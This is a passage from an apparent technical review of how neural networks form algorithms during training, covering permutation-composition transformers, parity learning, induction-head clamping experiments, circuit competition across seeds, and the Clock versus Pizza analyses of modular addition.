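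The finding about size also applies only to the range tested. MIT extrapolates it to much larger models such as GPT-4.1 in a news article about the study, *The unique, mathematical shortcuts language models use to predict dynamic scenarios* (2025), but these experiments provide little basis for doing so.

Changing the data order during this training also does not test the effect of the pretraining run. If every pretrained Pythia model of a given size starts from the same released weights, the 12 data orders still cover only one pretraining run. A different pretraining run might have produced weights that make the other mechanism more likely.

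*PolyPythias* (2025) makes it possible to check this by adding 45 pretraining runs to the Pythia models, for a total of ten seeds at each of five sizes. However, experimenters need to verify what differs between these models. The release includes 160M models labeled as having different initial weights but the same data order as the original. According to *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026), these models also started from the original weights, which makes them a slightly perturbed repeat of the original run. By the end of training, they were about as far from the original model as models trained on a different data order were. A large difference between two finished models therefore does not show that they started from different weights.

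When a network's initial weights are random, experimenters can separate their effect from that of data order with a crossed design, training one network for each combination of several sets of initial weights and several data orders. *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020) used this design on language tasks, varying the initial weights of the final classification layer. Initial weights and data order contributed similar amounts of variation. Holding either one fixed reduced the spread only slightly, so an experimenter who fixes one seed should still expect most of the variation between runs. A crossed design for permutations would show whether some initial weights lead to the same mechanism under every data order, or whether the result depends on the combination.

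### Why some models learn parity first

Parity-associative models first learned the parity of the arrangement across all 100 positions, and only then learned the arrangement itself. Associative models improved on both together.

Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Group Composition*, offer a possible reason why parity comes first. They analysed simple two-layer networks that learn to compose a fixed number of permutations, starting from very small weights. The task splits into mathematical components, and these networks learn the components of lower dimension first. With three objects, parity is one-dimensional and the remaining component is two-dimensional. If each permutation has its own input unit, the quantity that determines the order of learning is larger for parity by a factor of

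2^((k − 1)/2)

where k is the number of permutations. This is about 1.4 for two permutations and 23 for ten, so longer sequences should favour parity much more strongly.

This theory does not explain the associative models, which did not learn parity first. It covers networks without attention, and a transformer that can combine neighbours never has to process the whole sequence at once. Li and colleagues also trained their models on every prefix of each sequence, including very short ones, for which the theory predicts only a slight preference for parity.

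The training target may matter too. He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, trained four-layer transformers from scratch to compose permutations of five objects, also without written steps. When the networks had to output the arrangement at every position, whether they learned parity depended on the seed. Six of eight networks learned it on sequences of 32 permutations, five of eight on 64, and all eight on 128. The networks that learned parity got about one arrangement in 60 right, as expected from guessing among the 60 arrangements of the correct parity. The others got about one in 120 right, as expected from guessing among all 120 arrangements.

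When He and colleagues trained networks only on the final answer, none learned parity on sequences of 16 to 64 permutations, even when they had to output only parity. Li and colleagues required an output at every position in all their main experiments, so those experiments do not show how often the parity-associative algorithm would appear without intermediate targets.

In one additional experiment, Li and colleagues removed the intermediate targets. They wrote the permutations of three objects as English instructions, such as "swap positions 2 and 3", and trained Pythia-160M to output only the final arrangement. The pretrained model resembled the parity-associative algorithm, and the model with random initial weights looked more like the associative one. This is the reverse of the usual pattern for Pythia. The change in wording or the missing targets could explain the reversal, but so could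 chance, because the paper shows only one model of each kind. Until someone repeats the experiment with more seeds, the effect of pretraining is established only for the original version of the task.

### Changing what a model learns first

Gatmiry and colleagues steered their sorting networks by changing the scale of the initial weights. Li and colleagues instead first trained their models on another task, then on permutations.

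One preliminary task was to predict the next token in artificial documents. The vocabulary was the six permutations of three objects, and each document drew on four "topics" that used some permutations much more often than others. Models that started with random weights and learned this task first always went on to learn the associative algorithm. The same happened with a second set of topics.

As a control, the researchers gave models documents in which every permutation was equally likely at every position. This did not change how often each mechanism appeared, so extra training and familiarity with the tokens cannot explain the effect of the topics. But these documents contain no pattern to learn, so the effect could be specific to topics or could occur with any predictable text. Using documents in which each token depends only on the one before it would help to settle this.

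The other preliminary task was to output only the parity of the arrangement. After training on it, models of both families learned the parity-associative algorithm. Pythia models with random weights usually learn this algorithm anyway, so the results are more informative for GPT-2 and for pretrained Pythia, which switched from mostly associative to consistently parity-associative.

The researchers also added a term to the loss that rewarded an early layer for making parity readable, which consistently produced parity-associative models. When the term also rewarded the layer for keeping the current permutation readable, the models usually generalised better. How well a parity-associative model handles new lengths therefore depends partly on what else its early layers preserve.

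A third attempt had no obvious effect. The researchers trained five GPT-2 models on sequences of 10, then 25, 50 and 100 permutations, expecting short sequences to make parity less useful. Two models became associative and three became parity-associative. GPT-2 models normally split about evenly between the two mechanisms, so five runs could have revealed only a very large effect.

### Classifying runs after 10,000 steps

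Li and colleagues noticed that they could identify a model's mechanism early in training from the order in which it learned parity and arrangements. From then on, they classified models after 10,000 training steps by comparing how accuracy on parity and on arrangements changed with sequence length. They did not apply the full patching and probing tests to every run in these comparisons.

Stopping at 10,000 steps saves a lot of compute. With 900,000 training sequences in batches of 128, the full 20 epochs take about 140,000 steps, so an experimenter can train roughly 14 models to 10,000 steps with the compute needed for one full run. Measuring accuracy is also simpler than patching every layer. Without this saving, the researchers might have had to compare fewer settings or use fewer data orders.

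The disadvantage is that an error in the early label can look like an effect of training. The researchers do not report how often the early label agreed with the later signatures. If it is wrong with probability e for both mechanisms, and the true share of associative models is p, the expected observed share is

p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e.

If the label is wrong 10% of the time, a true share of 90% would appear as 82%. Such errors pull every result towards an even split, and a label with no information would give 50% whatever the models had learned. The strong contrast between pretrained and randomly initialised Pythia models shows that the label carries some information. The even split in GPT-2 is less certain, particularly if the label works less well for that architecture. In the sorting experiments, for example, success on longer lists identified the two-stage networks in one architecture but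 not in another.

The label is also least reliable for models that the researchers taught parity first. These models already compute parity when they start to learn permutations, so after 10,000 steps they may be better at parity than at arrangements even if they would later become associative. The early label would then mostly show that the preliminary training had worked. Patching the finished models would be a much better test of whether they still compute parity separately.

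An experimenter who classifies models too early in training can also mistake two mechanisms for one. In the experiment with gradually longer sequences, all five models generalised equally well on parity and arrangements after training on 25 permutations. Their performance differed only when the researchers moved them to 50, which the associative models could handle immediately and the others could not.

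Comparing parity with the full arrangement also detects only one kind of shortcut. He et al. trained networks on a different set of 60 operations, and the networks learned to sort these into groups of four. They identified the correct group almost perfectly and then guessed within it, so they were right about a quarter of the time. In *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?*, Yupeng Li (2026) found similar partial solutions in other transformers, with groups that do not correspond to parity. Experimenters using a new task therefore have to find out which shortcuts it allows before choosing an early label.

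Patching has limits here too. Li and colleagues stress that a model that uses an algorithm should show its signature, but another algorithm might produce the same one. The doubling pattern, for example, shows how quickly a model gathers information from earlier positions but not how it combines two permutations. The attention maps for associative models show a rough tree with extra and crossing links, which Li and colleagues interpret as several overlapping trees. The signatures are therefore better at ruling out the sequential and parallel algorithms than at establishing exactly what the models do.

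An experimenter can keep most of the savings by using both methods: label every run early, then choose some at random from each architecture and training condition, finish training them and apply the patching test. If the two labels agreed in all 20 runs tested from one condition, the error rate there would be at most 14%, with 95% confidence. Runs that fit neither mechanism should also go through the full test. Li and colleagues include this category in their results, and a model still in it after 10,000 steps may be learning slowly or using an algorithm that nobody has listed.

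## Following and intervening on circuits during training

Li and colleagues could predict early in training which algorithm a permutation-tracking model would use, but that prediction does not explain why the algorithm forms. To find out, experimenters have to follow a network through training and eventually intervene in the training.

### What a finished network leaves out

An ablation at the last checkpoint shows what the network relies on then, but an earlier mechanism may have done the same job and fallen out of use. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2024) reports an example in a two-layer transformer without MLPs. The input was two pictures, each followed by a label, and then one of the pictures again, and the network had to predict that picture's label. In the finished network, cutting the direct path from the first layer's heads to the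 output lowered accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points, to 99.98%. The same cut at earlier checkpoints increased the loss, so these heads had once contributed directly to the answer.

Remnants of early training can also survive after they stop being useful. Biderman and colleagues give the example of neurons that respond to only one class of image. Researchers once hoped these neurons would explain how networks classify images, but later studies found that they harm performance and are left over from early training.

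Even a component that the finished network uses may not have been needed for learning. The second layer of the picture-matching network had eight heads, and several of them did the same job. Accuracy was about 98% with only the strongest head active, and about the same with only that head removed. Singh and colleagues then trained the network again from the same initial weights, with just one second-layer head active throughout. They did this for each head, and the network learned the task every time, though more slowly than with all eight active.

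### Tracking a network over checkpoints

The simplest way to follow a circuit is to save checkpoints and take the same measurement on each, such as a head's attention or a probe's accuracy. This shows the order in which changes appear, but two changes that appear together may both result from a third.

Running an ablation at every checkpoint shows what the network's output depends on at each of those points, but not whether the growth of one component caused the rest of the network to learn. Singh and colleagues therefore class such measurements as correlational evidence about training, even though each one involves an intervention.

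Tracking a measurement during training is more informative when there is an independent reason to connect it with the behaviour. In *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, van Rossem and Saxe (2025) had such a reason in their study of parity in recurrent networks, which pass a hidden state from one input to the next. Their main network had 100 hidden units and was trained on every string of up to 10 bits. It then answered correctly on strings of up to 10,000 bits.

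To follow the algorithm as it developed, they recorded the hidden state after each training string and counted almost identical states as one. They also recorded which state followed each state when the network read a 0 or a 1.

The untrained network had few distinct states because its small initial weights kept them close together. As it learned the training strings, the states spread out into a tree, with a separate state for each string. The training loss then reached zero and states began to merge. Once so few remained that every further bit led back to an existing state, the network became accurate on strings of all lengths at once. Of the 103,460 pairs of states that merged, all consisted of two states that required the same answers whatever bits came next. If pairs had merged at random, this would have been true of about half.

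Merging can explain why a recurrent network generalises. The hidden state is all that the network carries forward, so it must treat two strings that lead to exactly the same state the same way from then on. If every new bit leads to a state already in the set, and the answers for those states are correct, the network will be correct on strings of any length. The measured states were only nearly identical, so this guarantee is approximate. Van Rossem and Saxe also checked that the average distance between states kept growing, which rules out an apparent merger caused by all the states shrinking together.

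They suggest that states merge because nearby states produce similar outputs. Suppose two strings need the same answers and the network already handles one of them correctly. Moving the other string's state towards the first then reduces the error. In their simplified theory, a pair that always needs the same answers merges if

C < N × G^(n − m).

Here N is the number of continuations in the training data, n is the length of the shortest continuation, and m is the length of the shorter of the two strings. G is the factor by which one step of the untrained network shrinks the distance between states, and C is an unknown constant that depends on the architecture. If n is 0 and m is 8, the right-hand side is 256N when G is 0.5 but about 2.3N when G is 0.9. Small initial weights, long strings and plenty of data should therefore favour merging.

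The experiments fit this prediction. Every network learned its training strings, but accuracy on strings of 100 bits jumped from 50% to 100% once there was enough data and the initial weights were small enough. Pairs that included a very short string did not merge, so the finished network had far more than the two states that parity needs. A standard algorithm could reduce them to two. Varying the data and the initial weights is a stronger test than tracking alone, but it does not isolate merging, because both settings affect many other aspects of training.

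Transformers don't pass a hidden state forward as recurrent networks do, and earlier work found that they don't fully generalise parity to arbitrary lengths. Van Rossem and Saxe therefore tested one-layer transformers on modular subtraction and addition instead. The number of distinct attention patterns rose and then fell, much like the number of states in the recurrent networks, but there was no such fall in the number of distinct hidden states.

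This result is weaker for two reasons. First, the number of states depended heavily on how close two attention patterns had to be to count as one. Much larger and much smaller thresholds gave a single state and every possible state, respectively, throughout training. Second, there is an argument that merged states in a recurrent network must lead to correct answers, but there is none for merged attention patterns. The parallel is a reason to investigate attention in transformers, but it does not establish that they learn algorithms in the same way.

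### The case for studying training

Biderman and colleagues argue that researchers too often examine finished models and patch their faults, when a science of AI should explain why training produced those faults. They propose three signs of progress, each harder to achieve than the last: the ability to predict a model's properties before training ends, to change the course of a run that is going wrong, and to design training that reliably produces the desired properties. They add that these abilities are not enough without an explanation, since a curve fitted to past runs can predict well without revealing a cause.

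Researchers had noticed that language models suddenly develop an internal representation of syntax before their grammatical abilities improve. Comparing checkpoints could establish only this order. By changing when the representation appeared, the researchers confirmed that it helped cause the improvement.

Biderman and colleagues also answer several objections. One is that engineering already works well without a theory of training. They reply that without one, engineers cannot anticipate failures or know whether a fix will work at another scale. Another objection is that training is too complex or random to explain, but they point out that thermodynamics and genetics successfully describe random processes. They accept that safety problems often need immediate fixes but attribute many recurring failures, such as jailbreaks, to the habit of repairing models after training.

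That last claim is hard to assess, because nobody has yet shown that a better understanding of training would have prevented those failures. The argument is much stronger for research on how circuits form, which is already about training.

### Holding parts of an induction head fixed

In 2024, Singh and colleagues intervened during training to find out what delays the formation of an induction head. Given A 0 B 1 A, this kind of head finds the earlier A and copies the 0 that followed it. The circuit has three parts:

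1. **Marking:** a head in an earlier layer copies each token to the next position, so the position of the 0 also records that A came before it.
2. **Matching:** at the final A, the induction head looks for a position that records a preceding A, and finds the 0.
3. **Copying:** the induction head copies the 0 to the output.

The picture-matching task has this form, with pictures in place of the letters. For a long time the network picked one of the two labels in its context and was right half the time. Then the loss fell suddenly as induction heads formed.

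A simple model shows how parts that depend on each other can produce such a delay. Suppose a network has to learn three numbers a, b and c whose product is 1, with a loss of ½(1 − abc)². Training then changes a at a rate proportional to

(1 − abc) × bc.

If all three numbers start at 0.1, this is about 0.01. If b and c are already 1, it is 0.9, or 90 times as large. Each number grows slowly while the others are small. If two are fixed at their final values, the third grows quickly from the start, and the loss falls smoothly.

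Singh and colleagues applied this idea to a transformer with one active second-layer head. They held part of the computation at its ideal value throughout training, which they call clamping. If the network learned the rest smoothly, the rest probably did not contain further parts whose learning depended on each other.

| Held at its ideal value | Left to learn | How the loss fell |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Everything | Long plateau, then a drop over about 200,000 iterations |
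| Marking | Matching and copying | Plateau, then a drop over about 75,000 iterations |
| Copying | Marking and matching | Short plateau, then a drop over about 50,000 iterations |
| Marking and matching | Copying | Smoothly |
| Marking and copying | Matching | Almost smoothly |

The researchers concluded that the sudden drop comes mainly from all three parts interacting. Earlier work focused on marking and matching, and often assumed that copying was easy.

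Clamping also showed which part was responsible when the circuit formed late. Using more kinds of picture or more labels delayed the whole circuit. When the researchers trained the parts separately, more kinds of picture slowed matching but not copying, and more labels did the reverse. Tracking only the complete circuit would have shown similar delays but not their different causes.

The researchers also directly compared clamping with tracking. At each checkpoint of an ordinary run, they replaced the second-layer head's attention with perfect attention and measured the loss to estimate how well the network could copy. Copying seemed to emerge suddenly, although it had developed smoothly under clamping. In the ordinary run, copying had received little useful training signal until the other parts were in place.

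Clamping activations avoids a problem with freezing weights. Singh and colleagues took trained first layers from three seeds and trained a new second layer on top of each. The second layer learned much faster when both layers came from the same seed. All three first layers did the marking, but they stored the results in different directions in the residual stream. An experimenter who used weights from another seed could mistake this mismatch for a real difficulty in learning the circuit.

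Clamped training is artificial. To hold marking fixed, for example, the researchers gave the second layer separate inputs for matching and copying, while in an ordinary network the two are mixed. The time a part takes to learn under these conditions may not equal the delay it causes in an ordinary run. The main results on the three parts held across five sets of initial weights. The effect of the number of labels was less consistent, and ordinary networks sometimes learned as quickly with 15 labels as with 10.

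In another experiment, the researchers clamped a second-layer head so that it attended only to the wrong label. The network still learned the task, by copying both labels and subtracting the wrong one. They had sometimes seen this circuit form without clamping when the task had only two labels, but they suspect that with more labels the partly formed circuit is too unreliable. Clamping can therefore reveal solutions that a network can use but that ordinary training might never produce, however many seeds an experimenter tries.

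### Which induction head wins

An induction head needs attention heads in two different layers, so a network with three layers and one head per layer can build the circuit in three places. Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, studied how the initial weights determine where it forms.

| Circuit | Marks the preceding token | Finds the match | Supplies the answer |
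|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 2 |
| 1–3 | Layer 1 | Layer 3 | Layer 3 |
| 2–3 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 3 |

They described the network with a few numbers instead of its roughly 200,000 weights. This works because the task treats all tokens alike. If A and B swap places throughout the data, the same rule still gives the right answers. On average, training therefore doesn't strengthen "attend to A" more than "attend to B". It can only strengthen general operations such as "attend to the same token" or "attend to the preceding position", which may use the original tokens or information that earlier heads have copied. Each operation corresponds to one direction in the space of possible weights, and one number gives its strength.

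Musat and colleagues proved that a network made only of these operations stays that way throughout training. The proof applies to updates averaged over all possible data and assumes a simplified transformer, in which the matrices that determine what each head copies are fixed and token embeddings do not overlap.

They did not prove that a network with ordinary random weights will move towards this simple form. A ball rolling exactly along the bottom of a valley or the top of a ridge stays on that line, but if it starts slightly to one side, it rolls back towards the line only in the valley. In the experiments, the weights did become more aligned with the simple form during training, as they would in a valley, but this evidence covers only the networks tested.

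#### Training with only four directions

The clearest test of the description used a separate two-layer network. Under the theory, this network had 28 directions, and only four grew appreciably during training. Three were the parts of an induction head, and the fourth stored which tokens usually go together.

The researchers then trained the network again, removing everything outside these four directions after each update. It learned much as before. This is stronger evidence than an ablation of the finished network because it shows that the other directions were not needed during training either. But the experiment used only one seed and 250 training steps.

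Ablations supported the proposed roles of the four directions. The full network was right 77% of the time when it had to use pairs of unfamiliar tokens given in the input, and 75% of the time with only the three induction directions. Removing any one of those three reduced accuracy to 5% or less.

Memorisation and the induction head also compete for the training signal. Memorisation develops first, and once it answers a question correctly, that question gives the network little reason to develop an induction head. Let r be the share of questions about tokens too rare to memorise, and v the share of the remaining questions in which the usual partner is the wrong answer. Strong memorisation reduces the average training signal for the induction head to a fraction

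r + (1 − r)v

of its original size, if the vocabulary is large. With r = 0.1 and v = 0.2, the signal falls to 28%. The induction head still forms, but later. Here the theory links the training data to the timing of a circuit through a specific cause, which tracking alone could not have established.

#### Several thousand starting points

In the three-layer experiment, Musat and colleagues made every token too rare to memorise, so the network had to build an induction head. They confined training to seven directions, namely the two ways of marking, three of matching and two of supplying the answer in the table above.

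They trained several thousand networks, each with its own seed. The seed set the initial strengths of two of the matching operations, those of circuits 1–2 and 2–3, to random values between 0 and 0.6. The other five strengths started at zero. Training stopped when the loss fell below 0.5, or after 12,000 steps.

The researchers kept the parts of one circuit at a time, removed everything else and measured the loss. They counted the circuit with the lowest loss as the winner. They tested every network on the same batch of examples, so differences in the test data could not affect the result. This causal test measures how well each circuit works alone, and few studies of this size attempt one on every run.

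In a plot of which circuit formed at different initial strengths, the 2–3 circuit had sharp boundaries with the 1–2 and 1–3 circuits. Near these boundaries, a tiny change in the initial weights could change which circuit formed. The boundary between 1–2 and 1–3 was more gradual.

Whether a circuit wins seems to depend on more than the size of its own initial weights. The 2–3 circuit tended to form when its own matching operation started out strong. But the 1–3 circuit benefited from a strong 1–2 match, which it does not use, and the 1–2 circuit seemed to need a strong start for both its own match and the 2–3 match, which belongs to a rival circuit.

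The proposed explanation is that the circuits interact. The 1–2 and 1–3 circuits both use layer 1 for marking, so they help each other. The 2–3 circuit competes with both because it uses the later layers differently. A strong 2–3 match may therefore help the 1–2 circuit indirectly by holding back the 1–3 circuit.

This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is mostly correlational. The researchers tracked the seven strengths in 12 runs, and the strengths appeared to fit the explanation. They could test it by starting networks where the 1–2 circuit usually wins and clamping layer 2's marking operation at zero. The 2–3 circuit could not form, so the 1–3 circuit should win more often without its main competitor.

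Choosing the winner by lowest loss may also hide mixed solutions. One of the three circuits will always have the lowest loss, even if the network uses two of them together. This could explain the gradual boundary between 1–2 and 1–3, which share a part. Reporting all three losses for each network would show how clear each win was. A loss of 0.5 corresponds to a probability of only about 60% for the right answer, so some networks may still have been changing when training stopped.

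The failure of the simple rule matters for other attempts to steer training. Gatmiry and colleagues suggested that the layer with larger initial weights developed first in their sorting networks. The induction-head results show that this explanation may not carry over to another task, because a larger initial weight can also help a different circuit. Similarly, in Singh and colleagues' picture-matching network, the head that learned fastest alone became the strongest when all eight heads trained together, but the order of the others did not match how fast they learned alone.

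The sharp boundaries may also explain why some recipes give the same circuit with every seed while others give a mixture. Nearly every run will produce the same circuit if the usual range of initial weights lies well inside one region, but if the range crosses a boundary, different seeds will produce different circuits, whether or not a researcher counts the same circuit in other layers as a different solution.

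We cannot yet say where ordinary networks fall on this map, because the experiment varied only two starting strengths. Ordinary initialisation gives every weight a random value, including weights outside the seven directions. A direct test would be to initialise three-layer networks with ordinary random weights, measure their seven strengths, predict the winner, and then train the networks to check the prediction.

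## Deciding whether two runs learned the same algorithm

To count the solutions a training recipe produces, an experimenter needs a rule for when two networks have the same one. For example, Musat and colleagues found that an induction head could form in three different pairs of layers. These count as three solutions if location is part of the rule, and otherwise as one.

### Four levels of sameness

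Researchers compare networks at roughly four levels, from strict to loose:

| Level | Two networks match if | Example of a test |
|---|---|---|
| Components | The same heads and layers do the same jobs | Remove the same head from both |
| Wiring | The same kinds of parts connect in the same way, wherever they are | Trace both circuits and compare the connections |
| Algorithm | They compute the same intermediate results | Patch an intermediate result in each and check the predicted answer |
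| Behaviour | They give the same answers | Run both on the same inputs |

A match at one level usually implies a match at the looser levels. However, two networks with the same wiring can do different things, because wiring does not determine what an MLP computes. For example, Cabannes and colleagues turned a copying network into a parity network by retraining only its second MLP.

Runs with different seeds will rarely match component by component, because a head's number within its layer is arbitrary. Swapping two heads in a layer, along with all their weights, leaves the network computing the same function, so a layer with eight heads has 40,320 equivalent orderings. A head's layer is less arbitrary, since information flows only from earlier layers to later ones.

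Trott proposes five ways in which circuits in two models might correspond:

- **Functional:** they do the same job.
- **Positional:** they are at the same depth, either in the same layer or at the same fraction of the total.
- **Relational:** they connect to other components in the same way.
- **Developmental:** they form at the same point in training.
- **Configurational:** their weights or activations have the same geometry.

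Trott regards only functional correspondence as necessary and treats other kinds of correspondence as further evidence. Runs can match in one way and differ in another. The previous-token heads in the Pythia models formed at a consistent time, but in the smallest model they tended to be in layer 3 for some seeds and layer 4 for others.

Similar timing is also weak evidence of a shared mechanism. The growth of this attention over training had an average correlation of 0.99 between models of the same size trained with different seeds, but the correlation between models of different sizes was 0.95. Any two curves that start low, rise at about the same time and level off will correlate strongly.

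### Two ways to add on a circle

The best-known disagreement about whether two runs learned the same algorithm concerns modular addition, in which a network adds two numbers and gives the remainder after division by a fixed number. On a 12-hour clock, for example, three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. Modular addition can also be a single step of an iterative task, such as keeping a running total with the update s_t = s_(t-1) + x_t (mod 59).

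In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained one-layer transformers to add modulo 59. They describe two algorithms that both begin by placing the numbers 0 to 58 around a circle. The number a sits at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/59 and k is the frequency. Consecutive numbers are neighbours at frequency 1 and 17 places apart at frequency 17.

The Clock algorithm, which earlier researchers had found in transformers, adds the two angles. Its score (logit) for a candidate answer c is

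cos(w(a + b − c)),

which is highest when c is correct. To add angles, the network has to multiply coordinates, because cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y. Attention can do this, since it multiplies what it copies by weights that also depend on the input.

The Pizza algorithm averages the two points instead. Their midpoint lies on a line through the centre of the circle, and the angle of that line, w(a + b)/2, identifies the sum. The midpoint can be on either side of the centre, so the network has to treat the two sides alike. It can do so by taking absolute values, which are easy for an MLP. The resulting score is

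|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)).

The extra factor is the distance of the midpoint from the centre. If a = b, the two points coincide and the factor is 1. If the points are almost opposite, the midpoint is close to the centre and the factor is almost 0. The table shows three pairs that all have the answer 20, at frequency 1.

| Pair | Difference | Clock score for 20 | Pizza score for 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
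| 10, 10 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 32, 47 | 15 | 1 | 0.70 |
| 25, 54 | 29 | 1 | 0.03 |

An experimenter can therefore distinguish the algorithms by checking whether the score for the correct answer depends on the difference between the inputs. Zhong and colleagues measure this with distance irrelevance, which is the average spread of correct-answer scores among input pairs with the same difference, divided by the spread among all pairs. A low value means the difference largely determines the score, as in the Pizza algorithm. The value was 0.85 for a network with ordinary attention and 0.17 for one whose attention was fixed to be uniform.

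Both networks answered every sum correctly, so they match in behaviour if only the final answer counts, but not if the scores count too.

The researchers also compared how the scores responded to small changes in the vectors for a and b. If a network only averages the vectors, changing either one has the same effect. The two responses were 99% similar in the uniform-attention network and 33% similar in the ordinary one.

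Zhong and colleagues got stronger evidence by altering the networks. Each network's embedding contained several circles with different frequencies, and they kept one circle at a time and removed the rest of the embedding. The uniform-attention network's accuracy then fell to zero at particular differences between a and b, as the Pizza formula predicts, while the ordinary network's accuracy did not depend on the difference.

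With one circle left, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the uniform-attention network's scores. The Clock formula was wrong for this network but still explained about 75%, because both formulas contain the factor cos(w(a + b − c)). A fairly good fit is therefore poor evidence that a network uses an algorithm unless the experimenter also tests the alternatives.

Using several circles compensates for the Pizza's weak spots. The uniform-attention network's main circles had frequencies 17, 3 and 44. For inputs that differ by 26, the factor is only 0.03 on the circle with frequency 17, but it is 0.53 at frequency 3 and 0.34 at frequency 44. Accuracy was 33% with one circle and 91% with three.

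### How width and attention shift the balance

To find out what determines the algorithm, Zhong and colleagues trained networks between these two extremes. They mixed ordinary attention M with a matrix J in which every entry is 1:

M′ = αM + (1 − α)J.

At α = 0 attention is uniform, and at α = 1 it is ordinary. In networks of width 128, low values of α gave the Pizza and high values gave the Clock, with a clear transition between them. In wider networks, the transition came at a higher α. The researchers suggest that extra width makes the linear layers more capable but helps attention less, since each attention weight is still a single number.

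As in the iteration-head sweep, each run had its own setting, so the results show the overall trend but not how often either algorithm appears at any one setting.

Whether a network counts as a Pizza or a Clock also depends on the threshold. Zhong and colleagues write that distance irrelevance is typically below 0.4 for the Pizza and above 0.4 for the Clock, but they drew the boundary using a cut-off of 0.6. Some networks may fit neither class, because a network can use some of its circles as Clocks and others as Pizzas.

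The main plots in the comparison include only networks with clearly circular embeddings, which were 34% of the networks with one layer, 10% with two, 12% with three and 6% with four. The embeddings of the other networks formed lines or more complicated curves, and the paper leaves their algorithms for later work.

The 34% is the share of networks in which Zhong and colleagues could see circles clearly, and the share that used circles may be higher. The researchers looked for circles with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most. If two circles have about the same size, this method can mix them and show a tangled curve.

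### One procedure for both

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that the Clock and the Pizza are two versions of one procedure based on the Chinese Remainder Theorem. The theorem lets one solve a problem with a large modulus by solving it with several smaller ones. For example, to find 7 + 7 modulo 15, one can first find that the sum leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and a remainder of 4 when divided by 5. The only whole number from 0 to 14 with both remainders is 14.

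This can't work exactly for 59, which is prime, but a network can do something similar with circles. At frequency 17, numbers that differ by 7 are neighbours on the circle, because 7 × 17 is one more than a multiple of 59. A neuron that responds most to the answer 0 responds almost as strongly to 7 and 52, and a little less to 14 and 45. At frequency 3, the nearest neighbours of 0 are 20 and 39, followed by 40 and 19. Each circle narrows the answer to a group, and only 0 is near the centre of both groups. McCracken and colleagues call such a group an approximate coset.

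They also calculated how many frequencies this requires. Suppose a network uses m frequencies chosen at random for addition modulo n. With probability at least ρ, the correct answer leads every other answer by more than a fraction δ of its own score if

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1).

Five frequencies are enough to give a lead of 10% with 90% probability when n is 59, and nine are enough when n is 5,900. In the experiments, the number of frequencies grew roughly with the logarithm of n, both in transformers of both kinds and in networks without attention. The exception was networks with one hidden layer and no trained embedding, which use every available frequency. That would be 29 for modulus 59, and the researchers do not know why these networks use them all.

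McCracken and colleagues trained networks with one to four layers under many settings. They found that the input to a neuron in the first MLP was usually close to a wave in a plus a wave in b:

cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ′).

Replacing the neurons with fitted waves kept accuracy at 100% across much of the range of settings, so the description captures enough of the computation to produce the right answers. In transformers with more than one layer, fitting the later neurons also required waves in a + b.

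If the model used the Clock and attention had already added the angles, the input to these neurons would follow cos(w(a + b)). A sum of a wave in a and a wave in b cannot approximate that, so a good fit suggests that the model had not finished the addition before the MLP.

Whether all these networks share one algorithm depends on how much detail the algorithm includes. McCracken and colleagues compare their procedure to breadth-first search, which a programmer can write with a linked list or a queue. They accept that Clock and Pizza circuits could compute the procedure's steps in very different ways. If they do, the original finding of two mechanisms is compatible with the finding of one algorithm.

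A looser description is still useful because it excludes, for example, a network that memorises all 3,481 sums, and it ignores differences that hardly anyone would count as separate algorithms, such as which frequencies a network uses. There are 118,755 ways to choose five of the 29 frequencies, so if two networks had to use the same five to count as the same solution, almost every run would produce a new one. But an experimenter who wants to know whether a network multiplies coordinates or averages them needs the more detailed description.

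McCracken and colleagues describe a similar disagreement over networks that compose permutations. One team proposed a general algorithm for these tasks. A second team trained networks under the same conditions and concluded that they used cosets instead, so the disagreement may come from how the teams interpreted the networks rather than from the networks themselves.

### Do the two networks have the same geometry?

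A later paper by several of the same researchers, *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025), makes the stronger claim that the Clock does not occur naturally in practice and that the supposed Clock networks contain the Pizza's geometry. This claim is about what the networks compute, so describing them at a different level cannot settle it.

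One test is to group the neurons by frequency and plot each group's inputs for every pair a, b. If the network learned the Clock algorithm, the points should form a circle, because all pairs with the same sum should land on the same point on it. If it learned the Pizza algorithm, they should form a filled disc, because the midpoints of pairs lie throughout the inside of the circle.

The researchers proved that the shape depends on how the neurons' waves line up. If each neuron has the same phase for a as for b (φ = φ′ in the formula above), the group forms a disc with the coordinates

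(cos wa + cos wb, sin wa + sin wb).

If the phases are independent, the group forms a torus (the surface of a ring doughnut), which keeps the positions of a and b separate. A Clock is impossible under either condition. The theorem assumes that the neurons have the wave form, so the conclusion about real networks depends on measurements.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues analyzed the two trained models that Zhong and colleagues had released as examples of the Clock and the Pizza. In both, two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variation in the group they examined, and the points formed nearly identical discs. The filled shape is evidence against the Clock, which would produce a circle. A circle also needs only two dimensions, so the 99% figure alone would not rule out the Clock. The neurons in both models also responded most strongly when a and b were close, and the researchers report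 similar results across hundreds of circuits.

Using the original models gives much better evidence than training new ones, because a different training recipe can't explain the result. But the plots are correlational and show only the input to the first MLP. Zhong and colleagues measured scores at the output, where the two models differed.

Some of these findings are easy to reconcile. The test with small changes to the vectors, for example, uses inputs that no actual number produces. Two networks could handle each of the 3,481 pairs in the same way and still respond differently to such changes.

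It is harder to explain why the supposed Clock network's accuracy did not depend on the difference between a and b when only one circle was left. With a disc, the signal should be very weak when a and b are nearly opposite each other on the circle. Perhaps later parts of the network compensate, or removing the other circles changed how its attention worked.

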